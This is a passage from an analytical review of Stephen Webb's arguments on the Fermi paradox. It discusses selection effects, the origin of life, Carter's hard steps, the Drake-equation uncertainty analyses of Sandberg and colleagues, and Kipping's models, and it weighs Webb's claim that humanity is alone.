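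Such luck needn't surprise us, because observers can only find themselves where conditions allowed them to arise. This is called an observation selection effect. Even if only one planet in a trillion had a steady enough climate, the universe would still contain many such planets, and anyone who evolved on one would find that its climate had been steady for billions of years.

But observers would see the same thing if half of all planets had steady climates. The selection effect explains how we could be here despite long odds, but it isn't evidence that the odds were long. Waltham's near miss is a better clue, though it involves only one moon, because our existence requires the Moon to be below the limit but doesn't require it to be close to the limit.

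### The origin of life

Some people argue that life is too complicated to have arisen by chance (Solution 64). The blood protein serum albumin is a chain of 584 amino acids, each of which can be any of 20 kinds. The chance of assembling it at random is 1 in 20⁵⁸⁴, or about 1 in 10⁷⁶⁰. Webb answers that the protein didn't have to form in one step. There are only 10²⁰ possible chains of 20 amino acids drawn from ten kinds, and he thinks there was time for all of them to form on the early Earth. Useful short chains could then have joined into longer ones (page 279).

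It is also hard to explain how either DNA or proteins could have come first, since cells need proteins to copy DNA and DNA to make proteins. RNA, a simpler relative of DNA, can both store information and speed up reactions, so it may have come before both. Webb admits that we don't know how the first RNA formed.

Gerard Foschini's calculation in Solution 52 is open to much the same objection as the serum albumin calculation. He imagines an object that encodes 26 numbers from advanced mathematics, and finds a probability of 10⁻²⁶⁴ that the universe would ever produce it if the laws of physics don't favour it. But that is the probability of the parts falling into place at random, and a mathematician could easily make one deliberately out of beads.

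Webb's own contribution is Solution 66, in which life needs two planets. The chemist Steven Benner suggested that the minerals needed to make RNA were more likely to be available on early Mars than on Earth. If life had to start on one planet and move to another, it might be very rare. Webb advises readers not to accept this solution yet (page 291).

A more promising approach is to ask what we can learn from how early life appeared. It was here within about 700 million years of the Earth's formation, and Webb long thought this made it almost certain that life starts easily. He changed his mind because of Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs (Solution 65):

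P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H|E) is the probability of a hypothesis H given some evidence E. P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before we had the evidence. P(E|H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of E.

In Webb's example (pages 285 and 286), 1 percent of people are alien shapeshifters. An app identifies 80 percent of the aliens but also wrongly flags 9.6 percent of humans. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 80 of the 100 aliens and about 950 of the 9,900 humans, so a flagged person has only a 7.76 percent chance of being an alien. Most doctors who see the same numbers in a question about breast cancer answer 70 to 80 percent, because they neglect the prior probability of 1 percent.

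David Spiegel and Edwin Turner applied this reasoning to the origin of life in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011). They assumed that life has a constant chance per year of starting while a planet is suitable, and tried three priors for that chance. The choice of prior affected the answer much more than the evidence did. With some reasonable assumptions life is common, and with others it is extremely rare. Webb stresses that this doesn't show life is rare. His best guess is still that life is common, but we can't be confident in it (page 289).

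The evidence is weak partly because of another observation selection effect. Kipping (2025) gives an example in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. Suppose intelligence always takes 3.7 billion years to evolve after life begins, and Earth will remain habitable for another 0.9 billion years. Life then had to begin at least 2.8 billion years ago for intelligence to evolve while Earth is habitable. We would therefore see an early start even if life rarely begins.

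Kipping reduces the dependence on priors by comparing the hypothesis that life starts quickly on a planet like Earth with the hypothesis that it starts slowly. If T is how long Earth is habitable and t is the time before the first evidence of life, the odds in favour of a quick start are at least T/2t for the dates he uses. He takes T to be 5.3 billion years, starting with the first oceans 4.4 billion years ago.

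The odds then depend on t. Fossils 3.7 billion years old give odds of 3.8 to 1, and chemical traces 4.1 billion years old give 8.7 to 1. A recent study put the last common ancestor of all living things at 4.2 billion years ago, which raises the odds to 13 to 1. Kipping counts anything above 10 to 1 as strong evidence.

He warns that the new date may be wrong. According to *Beyond the Drake Equation* (2023), the oldest generally accepted evidence of life is only 3.48 billion years old. With that date, Kipping's formula gives about 3 to 1. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) adds that researchers have disagreed about how to set up the calculation.

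The prior still matters at odds of 13 to 1. Someone who gave a quick start a 50 percent chance should now give it 93 percent, but someone who gave it 1 percent should go up to only about 12 percent. Kipping's result also applies only to planets like Earth, which could be rare.

Spiegel and Turner point out that a second, independent origin of life would be much better evidence. We had to find ourselves on a planet with life, but our existence doesn't require life to have started anywhere else. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, likewise conclude that the most direct way to measure how often life starts is to look for signs of it on planets around other stars.

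### Complex cells and Carter's difficult steps

For at least a billion years, all life on Earth consisted of prokaryotic cells. Then one cell took in another and both survived. The inner cell's descendants became mitochondria, which supply eukaryotic cells with energy. As far as we know, this happened only once on Earth. Solution 67 is that it never happened on other planets.

Nick Lane and William Martin give a reason why prokaryotes can't become complex without such a merger (pages 296 to 298). A cell gets its energy from a small voltage across a membrane. The membrane is so thin that the electric field is about 30 million volts per metre, and the cell needs genes close by to control it. A larger prokaryote has more membrane and therefore more energy, but it also needs more copies of all its genes (giant bacteria have thousands), so each copy has no more energy than before. Mitochondria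 solve this problem by keeping a small set of genes beside their own membranes, which lets the rest of the cell grow more complex.

This explains why complex life needed a merger, but it doesn't show how improbable the merger was. Webb considers it at least plausible that life elsewhere has remained single-celled.

The evolution of the complex cell may be one of several "difficult steps" in an argument by the physicist Brandon Carter (Solution 51). Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year life, although evolution and the lifetimes of stars seem unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long, the match would be an unexplained coincidence. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so most planets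 never produce observers and the few that do usually produce them late.

If a planet must complete n difficult steps, each unlikely to happen in the time L for which it is habitable, its chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Half of the planets that succeed do so by L/2^(1/n), which for 12 steps is 94 percent of the available time. If Earth has a billion years left, we arrived after about 83 percent, which Webb calls "impressively close" (page 216). But four steps would give 84 percent, a much closer match. With 12 steps, only about one successful planet in nine would finish as early as ours did.

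The predicted number of intelligent species depends heavily on the number of steps. Webb supposes that there are 10²² planets, each habitable for 10 billion years, and that each step typically takes a trillion years. With 12 steps, his formula predicts 10⁻¹⁵ intelligent species in the universe, so we would almost certainly be alone (page 217). With four steps, the number Andrew Watson proposed, it predicts about 400 billion, or roughly one per galaxy.

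Carter's steps also lower Kipping's odds. Kipping treats everything between the first life and intelligence as a single slow process. If that process were instead four difficult steps, life would have had to start even earlier to leave time for them, so an early start would be weaker evidence. The odds would fall from T/2t to about T/5t, or 5 to 1.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any difficult steps at all. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, the eukaryotic cell, animals, and humans. The main reason to think each was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once. But there are other possible reasons:

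- Earlier attempts may have died out without leaving a trace.
- The first success may have taken over the available resources and prevented a second.
- It may have changed the planet so that nothing similar could start again. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the conditions in which life began.

The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how easily we could miss a repeat. Its ancestors acquired photosynthetic bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did the same. Only three such species are known, and if they had gone extinct a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. But its ancestors were already eukaryotes, so *Paulinella* is weaker evidence of how easily two prokaryotes could merge.

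Mills and colleagues also explain our late arrival differently. Humans need at least 53 percent of today's oxygen level, which Earth reached reliably only about 400 million years ago, so we could have lived here only during the last 9 percent of its history. Livio had similarly objected that a star's radiation might affect how quickly its planets become suitable for complex life.

This is a good reply to Carter's claim that nothing obvious could have delayed us. It doesn't fully explain the coincidence he described, because we still need to know why oxygen took most of Earth's habitable lifetime to build up. The rise in oxygen may also have been unlikely. Mills and colleagues acknowledge this, and don't claim to have disproved Carter's model. Telescopes could help settle the matter. If producing oxygen is the difficult part, we should find many planets with life but few with oxygen-rich air.

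### From tools to consciousness

Many animals use tools and some make them, so Webb doesn't think toolmaking alone can explain the silence (Solution 68). Steady technological progress may be rarer (Solution 69). Neanderthals made good stone tools for more than 100,000 years with little improvement. But about one in ten of the species in our branch of the family tree kept innovating, and Webb says that if the same proportion held elsewhere, the odds of finding someone "wouldn't seem so bad" (page 305).

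Webb takes human-level intelligence more seriously (Solution 70). People often argue that evolution favours intelligence by citing a graph in which brain size relative to body size rises until it reaches the human level. Charles Lineweaver replies that a graph of nose size would show the same trend leading to elephants. If we pick a species' unusual feature and trace it through the species' ancestry, we will always find a trend towards that species.

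Crows are better evidence that intelligence is not rare. Their last common ancestor with us lived about 310 million years ago and had a small brain, yet crows evolved abstract reasoning with a very different brain structure from ours. Webb answers that crows show no sign of building radio telescopes, and that only one of the 50 billion or so species that have lived on Earth has built them. That figure makes intelligence look rarer than it may be, since most of those species were never close to evolving it. Mills and colleagues also suggest that humans may have kept other species from reaching our level of intelligence by reaching it first.

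It is similarly uncertain whether language would evolve elsewhere (Solution 71). Other animals communicate, but Webb finds no evidence that any of them can combine symbols into endless new meanings. He thinks we acquired speech through a series of lucky changes that first served other purposes. Our low larynx, for example, lets us make more vowel sounds but also makes us more likely to choke.

Science might seem even less inevitable (Solution 72). Aboriginal Australians have maintained their culture for up to 50,000 years without developing modern science. China led the world in technology for centuries but didn't develop it either. Even after the Greeks began doing science, modern science took nearly 2,000 years to develop. Webb replies that a delay of 2,000 or even 20,000 years hardly matters on a cosmic scale (page 321). If the history of the universe is compressed into one year, as he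 does, these delays last about 5 and 46 seconds. Science also needs to be invented only once, because it works so well that it spreads.

This is convincing as long as the species survives. Animal species typically last millions of years, long enough for many delays of 20,000 years. The reasoning would fail only if most species were incapable of science or died out unusually early, which are the problems of intelligence and survival again.

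The novelist Peter Watts proposes that intelligence can exist without consciousness (Solution 73). Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain can avoid obstacles they aren't aware of seeing. One man who was completely blind by the usual tests walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything. Perhaps most intelligent species always act without awareness, and have no wish to explore or to talk to us. But a species can spread without being conscious. Bacteria presumably have no wish to spread, yet they have colonized almost every part of the Earth.

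## Webb's argument that we are alone

Webb gives his own answer last, as Solution 75, "The Fermi Paradox Resolved" (pages 331 to 337), but he immediately denies having resolved the paradox. The evidence is so thin, he says, that honest people can reach opposite conclusions, and this is the answer that makes the most sense to him. He also admits to a bias, as an optimist who would like our descendants to spread through the Galaxy. If we are going to do that, he can't see why nobody has done it already.

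His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We have had no visitors and heard no signals, although other civilizations would have had plenty of time to reach us.
2. The huge number of planets doesn't show that others exist, because we don't know the odds that a planet will produce a civilization.
3. Beings we could talk to would have to meet a long list of requirements.
4. Evolution doesn't aim at any of these, so we have no reason to expect them to come together elsewhere.

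He concludes that such beings don't exist.

### Planets and Graham's number

By one estimate, which Webb thinks may be optimistic, the Galaxy has 100 billion habitable, Earth-like planets. The universe has about 500 billion galaxies, which would make 5 × 10²² such planets in total (page 332). Webb's physicist friends think we can't be alone among so many.

Webb replies that even 50 sextillion might be a small number. He compares it with Graham's number, an upper limit the mathematician Ronald Graham found for the answer to a puzzle about committees. It is too large for ordinary notation, so Webb writes it with arrows. One arrow means a power, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑4 is 3 raised to the power of that number, which already far exceeds the number of particles in the known universe.

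Graham's number is the last in a sequence of 64 numbers. The first is 3↑↑↑↑3. Each later number is written the same way, with as many arrows between its threes as the value of the previous number. If the odds of intelligent life were 1 in Graham's number, 50 sextillion planets would make no difference (page 334).

Webb's point is that the number of planets proves nothing unless we also know how low the odds could be. He doesn't suggest that the odds are really as low as in his example, and he could have used a much smaller number. The chance of assembling serum albumin at random, 1 in 10⁷⁶⁰, would also make 5 × 10²² planets irrelevant. His point is correct, but it doesn't show that the odds are low.

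### Ten requirements

Webb gives ten requirements, though he doesn't number them. Life must begin, and conditions must stay suitable for billions of years. Complex organisms must appear, with senses enough like ours for us to communicate. They then need high intelligence, self-awareness, tools, a language we could understand, social groups, and science with mathematics. Webb is willing to grant that life has started in many places.

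Webb points out that on Earth, bacteria, fungi and plants never evolved high intelligence and among animals only humans did, while millions of species survive without it. When we look for beings with all ten features, "we're searching for ourselves" (page 337), and Webb thinks it somewhat arrogant to expect to succeed.

He puts no odds on the requirements. As an illustration, which is not Webb's, suppose that they are ten independent steps with equal odds. This is how many civilizations we would expect ever to arise:

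| Odds at each step | In the Galaxy (100 billion planets) | In the universe (50 sextillion planets) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98 million | 49 quintillion |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 5 trillion |
| 1 in 20 | 0.01 | 5 billion |
| 1 in 300 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.008 |

Ten steps with odds of 1 in 20 each would leave nearly every galaxy without a civilization, even though those odds don't seem extreme for any one step. The result is also very sensitive to the odds, since lowering them from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 at each step divides the number of civilizations by 1,024.

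"Alone in the Galaxy" and "alone in the universe" are therefore very different claims. At 1 in 20, we would probably be alone in the Galaxy but share the universe with 5 billion other civilizations. Webb doesn't distinguish between them. He asks why nobody has colonized the Galaxy, then considers what it would mean to be the only conscious species in the universe. The silence is mainly evidence about our own Galaxy, so the claim about the universe has much less support.

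### The sieve in the first edition

Webb reached the same conclusion in 2002 with a different argument, but he was unhappy with how he had presented it (page 331). Johnston (2015), a blogger who read the first edition, describes that argument in *A Further Comment on Fermi's Paradox and the Galactic Scarcity of Software*. Webb compared the hurdles to the sieve of Eratosthenes, an ancient method for finding prime numbers. To find the primes up to 120, you cross out the larger multiples of 2, then those of 3, 5 and 7, and many numbers get crossed out more than once. In the same way, each hurdle eliminates some of the Galaxy's trillion or so planets and moons, often ones another hurdle has already eliminated, until only Earth remains.

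The comparison shows how a series of modest hurdles could have the same effect as one enormous hurdle, but not why only one planet would be left. The sieve leaves 30 primes among the first 120 numbers and almost 38 billion among the first trillion. Johnston similarly doubts that the hurdles eliminate every candidate but one, because planets have turned out to be common.

Readers also disagreed about Webb's conclusion. Johnston took him to mean that we are alone in the Galaxy, whereas Brandt-Erichsen, in *Book Review*, took him to mean that we are alone in the universe.

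### Objections to the list

The ten steps may not be independent. Animals that live in groups have more use for language, and toolmakers have more use for intelligence. Suppose intelligence has a 1 in 20 chance of evolving, but self-awareness, tools, language and social groups each follow it half the time. If the other five steps stay at 1 in 20, the expected number of civilizations in the Galaxy rises from 0.01 to about 98.

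Webb's best defence is that these traits don't always occur together on Earth. Dolphins, for example, are intelligent and social, but Webb says in a 2024 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Stephen Webb on Where Are the Aliens?*, that they won't build rockets however bright they are.

Two of the requirements, familiar senses and a language we could understand, matter for conversation but not for detection. We might never learn to talk to aliens who communicate by smell, but we could still notice their engineering or self-replicating probes. If we drop both and give each of the other eight steps odds of 1 in 20, about four civilizations remain in the Galaxy.

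Webb could reply that technology needs *some* language, since each generation has to learn from the last, and that a species unable to sense the stars might never try to reach them. These replies would restore part of what the two steps contributed. He could also limit his conclusion to beings "with whom we can communicate", as he does on page 335, but he would still have to explain why we see no engineering by anyone else.

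Science is an odd item on the list. Webb argued in Solution 72 that it is not an obstacle, because even long delays in developing it hardly matter on a cosmic scale. If nearly every species that meets the other nine requirements eventually develops science, requiring it adds almost nothing to his case.

His best defence is again in the interview, where he describes obstacles that waiting might not remove. Inhabitants of a planet several times as massive as Earth might find it very hard to reach space with chemical rockets. In a compact planetary system, the planets disturb one another's orbits so much that an alien Newton might struggle to work out the law of gravity from them. A planet might also lack a dense source of energy. These are real difficulties, but Webb doesn't show that they would affect most planets.

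That leaves the claim that evolution doesn't aim at creatures like us. In the interview Webb asks why aliens, who would share nothing with us but the chemistry that came before life, should have abilities that our own relatives, such as elephants and frogs, never developed. But evolution can repeatedly produce things it doesn't aim at, such as wings, which evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Webb has better evidence in the fact that human-level intelligence has appeared only once on Earth. That evidence would be stronger if we could rule out the suggestion by Mills and colleagues that humans prevented a second case by evolving it first.

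### Are biologists more sceptical?

Webb says his friends in the life sciences expect life elsewhere but are much more sceptical than his other friends about intelligent life, and he sides with them (pages 334 and 335). Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues (2025) tested a similar belief about biologists and physicists in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*. In early 2024 they asked scientists whether at least basic life is likely to exist elsewhere in the universe. Of 521 astrobiologists, 86.6 percent agreed, as did 88.4 percent of 534 other scientists. Physicists and biologists did not differ significantly.

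This counts against the general idea that physicists are more optimistic, but it doesn't quite test Webb's claim, which is about intelligent life. Vickers and colleagues asked only astrobiologists about intelligent life. Of those who replied, 58.2 percent agreed that beings at least as intelligent as humans are likely to exist somewhere in the universe, and 10.2 percent disagreed. Most of these specialists therefore reject Webb's conclusion if it covers the whole universe, though they could still accept it for the Galaxy.

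Astrobiologists also seem to place the main difficulty earlier than Webb does. Agreement fell by 19 points from basic life to complex life, but by only 9 more from complex life to intelligence. Seven of Webb's ten requirements come after complex organisms.

Vickers argues in *Do aliens exist?*, an article about the results, that even pessimists should expect basic life elsewhere. If there are 100 billion billion habitable worlds, and life has a one in a billion billion chance of starting on each, it would still start on about a hundred of them. Webb's comparison with Graham's number is aimed at this kind of argument. Although one in a billion billion sounds pessimistic, Vickers doesn't show that the odds couldn't be far lower.

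### Putting numbers on the uncertainty

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use the Drake equation to calculate what follows from our uncertainty about the odds. They argue that the paradox arises because people multiply their best guesses for its terms as if they were certain of them.

Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the mistake with nine made-up factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying their averages of 0.1 gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of having a civilization. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we would expect 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21 percent of cases. A few draws with many high values pull the average up to 100 civilizations, while half of all draws give fewer than about nine.

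They then applied this method to the real equation in two ways. First, they randomly recombined published guesses for each factor. Second, they chose a range for each factor themselves, such as 100 years to 10 billion years for the lifetime of a civilization. They were least certain about how often life begins. Their middle estimate was one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

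| | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their own ranges, after allowing for the silence | 53–99.6% | 39–85% |

With its own ranges, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an average of 27 million civilizations in the Galaxy, yet we are more likely than not to be alone. How much the lack of evidence for other civilizations changes these chances depends on what we think it rules out. Finding no signals from 1,000 stars barely changes them. The highest estimates of the chance that we are alone assume that an earlier civilization would have settled the Galaxy by now, so they are open to the same objections as Hart's argument.

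These results support Webb's point that the number of planets doesn't settle whether we are alone. But they depend mostly on the origin of life, the one requirement he is willing to grant. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, uncertainty about the origin of life gives a 41 percent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

The 50 powers of ten are a judgement rather than a measurement. If Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 that life starts quickly on planets like Earth hold up, they would make the lowest values much less likely. Sandberg and colleagues also treat the factors as independent. They checked two ways this might fail, gamma-ray bursts and life spreading between planets, and found only a modest effect.

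### From the Galaxy to the universe

Hart and Tipler argued from the absence of colonists or probes that nobody else has arisen in the Galaxy. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the argument to other galaxies. In his model, each galaxy has a small, constant chance per year, λ, of starting an "infection". This could be a swarm of self-replicating probes, or anything else that spreads at a fixed speed and stops the galaxies it reaches from producing observers. The fraction of galaxies infected by now is

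f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

where k depends on the speed, on when infections could first start, and on the expansion of the universe.

Suppose infections spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could start once the universe was 4.5 billion years old. They would have reached half of all galaxies by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever started one. If they spread at close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. In either case, if ten times as many galaxies had started infections, they would fill 99.9 percent of the universe.

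Kipping's result limits how many civilizations expand without stopping, rather than how many exist. In the ten-step illustration, odds of 1 in 20 at each step give about 10,000 civilizations per million galaxies. If fewer than one in 10,000 of those civilizations had started an infection, the slower infections would still have filled less than half of the universe. The result is therefore strong evidence for Webb's claim that we are alone only if a reasonable share of civilizations would expand in this way.

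There is also an observation selection effect. We could only have evolved in an uninfected galaxy, so we would find ourselves in one even if infections had filled 99.9 percent of the universe. Kipping considers the effect of adopting the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If observers arise in proportion to λ but only in uninfected galaxies, their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This is greatest when kλ = 1, at which point infections have filled 63 percent of the universe.

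That reasoning implies that others have existed and some have spread enormously, which is nearly the opposite of Webb's view. Kipping notes that there is no agreed theory for reasoning about such selection effects, and that his model is deliberately very simple.

### What Webb has said since

Webb brought the question to a much larger audience with a 2018 TED talk, "Where are all the aliens?", which has had more than 6.5 million views according to The Jim Rutt Show. He hadn't changed his mind by the 2024 interview, where he said he would bet that we are alone, though he might be wrong and partly hoped he was. He told Astronomy magazine that on a clear night it is "almost impossible to believe that we are alone". In the book he answers that feeling by noting that we can see only about 3,000 stars with the naked eye, few of which would suit our kind of life (page 335).

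In the interview, Webb combines his two arguments that we are alone. He says the hurdles together matter more than any one of them, which was the idea behind the sieve, and then asks why we should expect aliens to be like us.

He also describes a newer proposal by the physicist Tomonori Totani, in which we are alone in the observable universe but not beyond it. An RNA chain may need about 40 units to copy itself, and there are about 10²⁴ possible chains of that length. Webb says the right one wouldn't form by chance alone among the 10²² stars we can observe. But the whole universe might contain 10¹⁰⁰ stars, enough for life to start many times. Webb finds this interesting rather than likely. His comparison of chains with stars overlooks the huge number of chains a single planet could try. Webb makes much the same point about short protein chains in Solution 64.

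If we are alone, Webb believes, we have a duty to survive, because we would be the only part of the universe that knows it exists. He worries about climate change and engineered diseases but hopes that the hardest steps are behind us. The calculation by Sandberg and colleagues gives him some encouragement. When they take into account that we have detected no other civilizations, their estimate of how often life begins falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while their estimate of how long civilizations last falls by at most about half.
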